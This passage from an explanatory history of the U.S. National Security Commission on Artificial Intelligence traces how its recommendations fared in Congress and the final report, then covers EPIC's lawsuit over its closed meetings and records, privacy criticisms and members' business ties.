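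Most of the fall from 80 to 71, and perhaps all of it, came from a disagreement over "malign information", such as AI-generated propaganda from China or Russia. The staff had recommended an "offensive approach", including a new center where intelligence analysts would trace such material to its source. Schmidt supported all of the staff's proposals and thought they were "probably still not enough", according to Nextgov's *National Security AI Commission at Odds Over U.S. Response to Malign AI* (2020). Moore doubted that the commission knew how to attack the problem, and McFarland pointed out that nobody had clearly defined malign AI. The commissioners voted to remove the subject from the report and return to it later. They overruled Bajraktari's staff even though the chair backed the proposals, so they were doing more than approving whatever the staff gave them.

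The other five are harder to explain. They may have concerned the "digital ecosystem" of shared data, software and computing that the commissioners wanted for national security research. The published research chapter has a section on it with no numbered recommendations, only a note that the commissioners would develop them for the final report. Staff may also have merged some items while editing the set of 66 that Congress received.

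Although the material on disinformation was dropped in editing, Schmidt and Work's opening letter still listed defending democracies from AI-enabled disinformation first among the ideas behind the 66 recommendations. The final report covered the subject again and included a request for $30 million to respond to foreign malign influence, according to Federal Budget IQ (2021).

### From a working group's complaint to a change in the law

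One recommendation, concerning the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), is fairly easy to trace from start to finish. The JAIC, the Pentagon office responsible for spreading the use of AI across the military, reported to the department's chief information officer. Bajraktari's staff met JAIC officials in the spring of 2019. That September the applications working group concluded that small, successful AI projects were not changing the wider organization, and in November the commissioners called for stronger leadership from the top.

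In March 2020 they turned this into a specific proposal that the JAIC's director report directly to the secretary of defense. The House included the change in section 217 of its NDAA, H.R. 6395. In their September testimony, Schmidt and colleagues supported that section but said the director could report to the deputy secretary if the secretary delegated the job.

Congress chose the deputy secretary in the final bill, which it passed in December 2020 and enacted over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. In their October report, the commissioners had already changed how they described their March recommendation, calling it a direct line to the secretary "(or Deputy Secretary of Defense)". Congress therefore adopted the recommendation in full as described in October, but only in part as worded in March.

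In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that office one level lower, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

### Nineteen recommendations in the NDAA

The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the fiscal year 2021 act, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Tara Rigler, its former spokesperson, gave the same number to the newsletter The Batch, in *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). Besides the JAIC change, these recommendations included testing recruits' computational thinking, training personnel offices to recruit AI talent, and using an existing exchange program to bring in experts from technology companies.

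The commission had made at least 147 recommendations by then, so 19 is at most about 13 percent. That percentage understates its success with Congress, because many of the recommendations were for agencies and needed no new law. A fairer measure would count only legislative recommendations. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body on cybersecurity, got 25 of its 52 legislative recommendations into the same act, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2020).

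Congress also narrowed some ideas during drafting. The commissioners wanted the steering committee to connect the Pentagon with the intelligence agencies, but the House version left the intelligence agencies out. They wanted both a task force and a pilot program for the research resource, but the House bill provided only for the task force. An NDAA can authorize spending, but the money comes from separate appropriations bills, so even an NDAA that adopted every recommendation would not by itself have doubled the research budget.

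At Tama and Kirchhoff's rates, the government would fully adopt about 22 of the 71 recommendations approved in October, partly adopt 12 and ignore 37. For the 66 it received, the figures would be about 20, 11 and 34.

These numbers are only a rough guide. Tama and Kirchhoff counted only the recommendations that each commission's report emphasized most, and NSCAI's list includes minor items such as a $1 million annual grant program. They also followed each commission for two years after its report, while the NDAA passed two months after the October vote. The 19 came from the commission's work as a whole, so they are not comparable with the predicted 22.

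A more serious problem is that adoption does not prove influence. Several of the October recommendations endorsed things that were already happening, including a Navy community college and semiconductor provisions that both chambers had put in their bills. Rigler also told The Batch that the State Department had created a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the commissioners' July 2020 memo described it as a bureau that the department "has already proposed", so they may have helped get it created, but it was not their idea.

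### The final report

The commissioners approved the final report at a public meeting on 1 March 2021. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). The 756-page report has 16 chapters. The first eight cover defense and intelligence, and the rest cover the wider technological competition.

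The final report was designed for several kinds of reader. Someone with little time could read only the opening letters and introduction. The chapters contain the arguments, and the "Blueprints for Action" at the back set out which agency or committee should do what. The staff also drafted legislation for Congress and executive orders for the President. These drafts made the report more useful, because a congressional aide who agreed with a proposal could start from finished text.

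The commissioners had avoided ranking investments with dollar figures in 2019, but now they recommended specific sums for agencies. For fiscal year 2022, these included $8 billion for defense AI research and $1 billion for the intelligence agencies' information technology, according to Federal Budget IQ. They also wanted to triple the number of national AI research institutes and appoint an official for responsible AI in each national security agency and military service, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

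EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) welcomed the report's proposals for risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a stronger role for the federal privacy board. But the advocacy group objected that the commissioners had suggested a task force to consider legal restrictions without recommending any binding ones themselves. The criticism is fair, because the report came with draft laws on many other subjects.

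Bajraktari contributed a one-page *Letter from the Executive Director*, mostly to thank people. He praised the agencies that had lent him staff and the congressional aides who had worked with them. He wrote that nearly all the commission's partners agreed that AI was enormously powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. He acknowledged hearing concerns about AI and said the commission "took those concerns seriously", but did not say what they were or what the commission had changed in response. The letter's title, "The Beginning of the Beginning", repeats a phrase from Schmidt and Work's letter of October 2020.

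Bajraktari was more direct with WIRED in November 2021, a month after the commission closed. He took Congress's response as a sign that the group had done its job, and said "we enjoyed bipartisan support". He also said the commissioners had come to see American values as central to the competition, because the way the country used AI was "the one thing that makes us different from China". Congress was still considering proposals for senior officials responsible for AI and for formal privacy assessments.

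Some of the larger proposals took longer. In 2022 Congress created a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories, compared with the 40 percent the commissioners had requested, and raised it to 35 percent in 2025. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the research resource in January 2024, almost four years after the first-quarter memo. The chip industry and many universities had also lobbied for these measures, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

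Bajraktari kept promoting the commission's agenda after its mandate expired. Four days later, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organization to continue similar work, with Bajraktari as chief executive and Work on the board.

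## Closed meetings, conflicts of interest and the lawsuit over secrecy

The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, 16 months after it began work and only after a federal judge had ordered it to open its meetings. The order came in *EPIC v. NSCAI*, a lawsuit about two open-government laws.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it already has. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and it can withhold some material, including classified information and internal deliberations. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed in 1972, applies to bodies that advise the government. These bodies must announce their meetings in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), let the public attend, and make their papers available without waiting for a request. They can close the part of a meeting that deals with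 classified information.

### A year of closed meetings

The full commission met five times in its first year, on 11 March, 20 May, 11 July and 24 October 2019 and on 15 January 2020. According to EPIC, the commission announced none of these meetings in the Federal Register and opened none to the public. It acknowledged the March and July meetings in press releases a day later, and the May meeting after nine days. EPIC learned of another gathering, on 18 and 19 September, from a State Department schedule and a speaker's tweet. A later list of the full commission's meetings omits this gathering, so it was probably a smaller one.

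On 7 February 2019, before the commission had met, EPIC wrote to Schmidt, Work and other commissioners to ask for public hearings and got no substantive answer, according to its *Reply in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. It requested records from the Department of Defense two weeks later, and from the commission on 11 September. On 24 September it learned that the interim report was due in early November. It sued three days later, before the normal FOIA deadline but after the ten days the commission had to decide whether to speed up the request.

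EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) named the commission, the Department of Defense, Schmidt and Bajraktari as defendants. EPIC sued the two men in their official capacities, which meant it wanted court orders directed at the holders of their offices, not damages from them personally. The complaint describes Bajraktari in one sentence giving his job title, while Schmidt's entry has a long footnote about his past remarks on privacy.

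EPIC also asked for an emergency order to get the records before the interim report came out. The government replied that EPIC could debate AI policy without them. Judge McFadden refused the order on 16 October because EPIC had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The hearing revealed that the commission had no system for handling FOIA requests and that no one else had a request pending. The commission published its interim report in November without having released any of the records.

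### The December 2019 ruling on records

FOIA applies only to agencies, which it defines to include any "establishment in the executive branch". Congress used nearly the same words when it created NSCAI. In 1990 an appeals court ruled that FOIA applied to a nuclear safety board whose founding law had similar wording. EPIC also pointed to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same act as NSCAI but expressly exempted from FOIA. Congress evidently knew how to exempt a commission but did not exempt NSCAI.

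The government answered that the court should look at what the commission did. Under a 1971 decision about a White House office, a body counted as an agency if it had "substantial independent authority", and the government said a purely advisory commission had none. The government also argued that treating the commission as part of the executive branch might violate the separation of powers, because members of Congress had appointed most of the commissioners.

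On 3 December McFadden ruled for EPIC. He wrote that courts can choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only when a law is ambiguous, and that this law was not. He also reasoned that the 1971 test was for offices close to the President. He found it "somewhat ironic" that the government denied the commission's independence while stressing that the President had no control over it.

EPIC received its first 105 pages on 27 January 2020. In March the court ordered the commission to review 800 pages a month but did not set a pace for releasing them. A letter from the general counsel, Lueptow (2020), gives the results for that August.

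| What happened to the records | Records | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside as standard files that came with the computers | 24 | 290 |
| Removed as duplicates | 139 | 364 |
| Withheld in full | 33 | 75 |
| Released, some with redactions | 8 | 154 |
| Total | 204 | 883 |

EPIC therefore received about one page in six. Most of the rest was of no use to it, but the pace looks much less impressive with the duplicates and software files excluded. By then the commission had finished with most of the unclassified papers that all the commissioners had seen and was starting on staff materials.

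### The June 2020 ruling on meetings

After losing on FOIA, the government used the ruling as a defense against FACA. The Justice Department's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss FACA Claims* (Hunt, Shapiro and Feldon, 2020) argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. Several judges in the same court had said the same in earlier cases. The two laws also seemed to conflict, since FOIA lets an agency withhold its deliberations and FACA requires a committee to disclose drafts and working papers. The government also argued that FACA does not cover a committee made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees, and that the commissioners were permanent part-timers.

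McFadden rejected both arguments on 1 June. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), he explained that federal law has two definitions of "agency". Congress widened FOIA's definition in 1974 to include any establishment in the executive branch. FACA uses an older, narrower definition limited to bodies with substantial independent authority. The commission was an agency under FOIA but not under FACA, because it could not compel testimony or make binding decisions. It could therefore also be an advisory committee.

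The government had insisted in the fall that the commission only gave advice. The judge now agreed, which helped bring the commission under FACA. He had to set aside a comment in his December ruling that the commission probably had independent authority, which he said had not been essential to that ruling.

He also found that the commissioners were neither permanent nor part-time. They belonged to a temporary organization, had jobs elsewhere and met irregularly, which made them "intermittent" employees. Otherwise, an agency could avoid FACA by briefly putting private citizens on the payroll. He thought the commission could comply with both laws, and noted that FACA already incorporates FOIA's exemptions.

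The example of the Solarium Commission again counted against the government, because Congress had exempted that commission from FACA too. The government's best evidence of Congress's intent was the negotiators' report on the December 2019 act that extended NSCAI. The negotiators acknowledged President Trump's statement that he would treat NSCAI as separate from the executive branch, and wrote that they had always meant it to be an "independent entity". The judge did not discuss this passage. It is awkward for EPIC, but such a report is not law, and the act itself did not exempt NSCAI from FACA.

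The judge dismissed three of EPIC's claims because the law behind them allows suits only against agencies in the narrower sense. The two claims that succeeded relied on a court's power to order federal officers to do their duty, and only those two named Schmidt and Bajraktari. The ruling entitled EPIC to orders requiring "the Commission and its officers" to announce meetings, open them and make records available.

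The case ended with a settlement of EPIC's claim for attorney's fees. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that the court dismissed the case on 7 July 2021, four months after the commissioners approved their final report.

### What the public gained

NSCAI dated its request for public comments 22 May 2020 and published it six days later, four days before McFadden's FACA ruling. The lawsuit may still have influenced the request, since EPIC had long been asking for public input and NSCAI acknowledged in the notice that it was subject to FOIA. People could comment on the commission's whole mandate, the seven principles and every judgment in the interim report. The deadline was 30 September. By then the commissioners had approved two of their three sets of quarterly recommendations, and they voted on the third eight days later, so only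 the final report could draw on all the comments.

The commission announced its first public meeting two weeks in advance, and EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020) linked to a recording and the papers. The vote at that meeting was unanimous, so the commissioners had presumably settled any serious disagreements beforehand. The public learned more from the October meeting, where commissioners removed the proposals on malign information even though Schmidt supported them. They also approved the final report in public in March 2021.

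Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, expected the rulings to have a noticeable effect because the commission still had more than a year left. The rulings did open the formal votes to the public. But most of the inquiry took place in working groups, and the only public meetings in EPIC's chronology are those of the full commission.

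### Was secrecy justified?

In May 2019 the commissioners heard classified briefings on the government's AI strategies, and in July they heard more on foreign intelligence threats. Under FACA, they could have closed those sessions but not everything else, and some of their business was unclassified. Bajraktari planned to keep commissioners without the right paperwork out of the May meeting only until lunch, which suggests that the afternoon was not classified.

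The need for candor is a better argument for closing the rest. Executives may be reluctant to criticize the Pentagon, a customer, in front of reporters, and commissioners may find it harder to change their minds after taking a position in public. In a November 2019 speech that McFadden quoted in a footnote, William Barr, then the attorney general, made the broader argument that the executive branch's internal decision-making "cannot function properly if it is public". In court, the government relied on its reading of the statutes, not on the need for candor.

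The argument's weakness is that Congress had already considered candor and still required advisory committees to be open, apart from those it exempted. Openness also matters most before a report is finished, when outsiders can still point out mistakes. The commission could have held public hearings in 2019 and kept its drafting sessions small. That would probably have done little harm to its work, since voting in public in 2020 did not stop it from issuing more than 100 recommendations that year.

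### EPIC's objections on privacy

EPIC wanted access partly because it disliked what it could see of the commission's views. The interim report had a footnote sharply criticizing the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, and EPIC objected to its call for more "government access to data on Americans". The first release of records included an email exchange about the footnote, with the names redacted. EPIC found that the first working group records, released in spring 2020, mentioned the privacy risks of AI only once.

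EPIC also publicized an unattributed report from the commission's files that called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. This is weaker evidence, because the same report described the consequences of China's use of AI as "draconian", and a commission may keep a document without agreeing with it.

In its comments that fall, EPIC asked the commissioners to recommend government-wide rules based on two existing sets of principles, one of which EPIC had helped write. It argued that without "express, binding limits" the technology would soon outpace regulation, and that the commission could not "kick the can down the road". The final report included no such limits and did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons.

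### Business interests

EPIC complained that large technology companies "dominated" the commission. Counting Schmidt, a third of the members had ties to Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. That is not a majority, but these companies had a lot at stake. In 2019 Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were fighting over a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion.

Some of the commission's advice could benefit its members' companies. Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon belonged to the working group on national security applications. In the interim report, the commissioners called the Pentagon's AI infrastructure "severely underdeveloped" and said the government was making too little use of commercial AI. Both judgments may well be right, and people with no stake could have reached them. But an agency that acted on them would probably buy from companies like Oracle and Amazon,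 and outsiders could not see how the group had reached those judgments.

Schmidt's position was more complicated because he also invested in the field. In October 2019 EPIC told the court that he was on the board of Rebellion Defense, a startup that made AI products for national defense. Records released the following year showed that his ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, when such forms usually have at most a dozen, according to EPIC. The length suggests that he had many interests, which the rules required him to report, but it does not show that any of them affected his advice.

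The conflict-of-interest rules for commissioners were fairly narrow. Congress had made the commissioners federal employees, so the criminal conflict-of-interest law applied to them. It bars employees from working on a "particular matter", such as a contract, that would affect their own finances or their outside employer's, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. The law usually doesn't cover general policy advice, so a commissioner could recommend that the Pentagon buy more cloud computing while running a company that sold it. FACA also calls for a balance of viewpoints on advisory committees, but EPIC did not sue over the commission's membership.

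The commissioners never had to answer the criticism in court, because EPIC's claims were only about meetings and records. The obvious defense is that Congress wanted these executives, since much of the country's AI expertise was in a few companies, and the legislators who chose them knew where they worked. That is a good reason to have them on the commission, but it weakens the case for closed meetings. In its own brief, the government described FACA as partly a safeguard against self-interest in committees' recommendations.

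### Bajraktari's part

It is unclear who decided to keep the meetings closed. Bajraktari ran the staff who arranged them, so he must have known that nobody was announcing them, and he could have raised the issue with Schmidt and Work. EPIC's complaint holds him responsible only as executive director and does not accuse him of any separate act. Lueptow arrived after the first two plenaries, so the commission may have begun closing its meetings without much internal legal advice.

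Other people handled most of the public response. Justice Department lawyers argued the case in Bajraktari's name, Lueptow corresponded with EPIC about the records, and Michael Gable, the chief of staff, signed the request for comments. Tama and Kirchhoff's memo on successful commissions would not have encouraged more openness. EPIC noted that it made no recommendations about transparency or public participation, though EPIC could see only the parts the government left unredacted.
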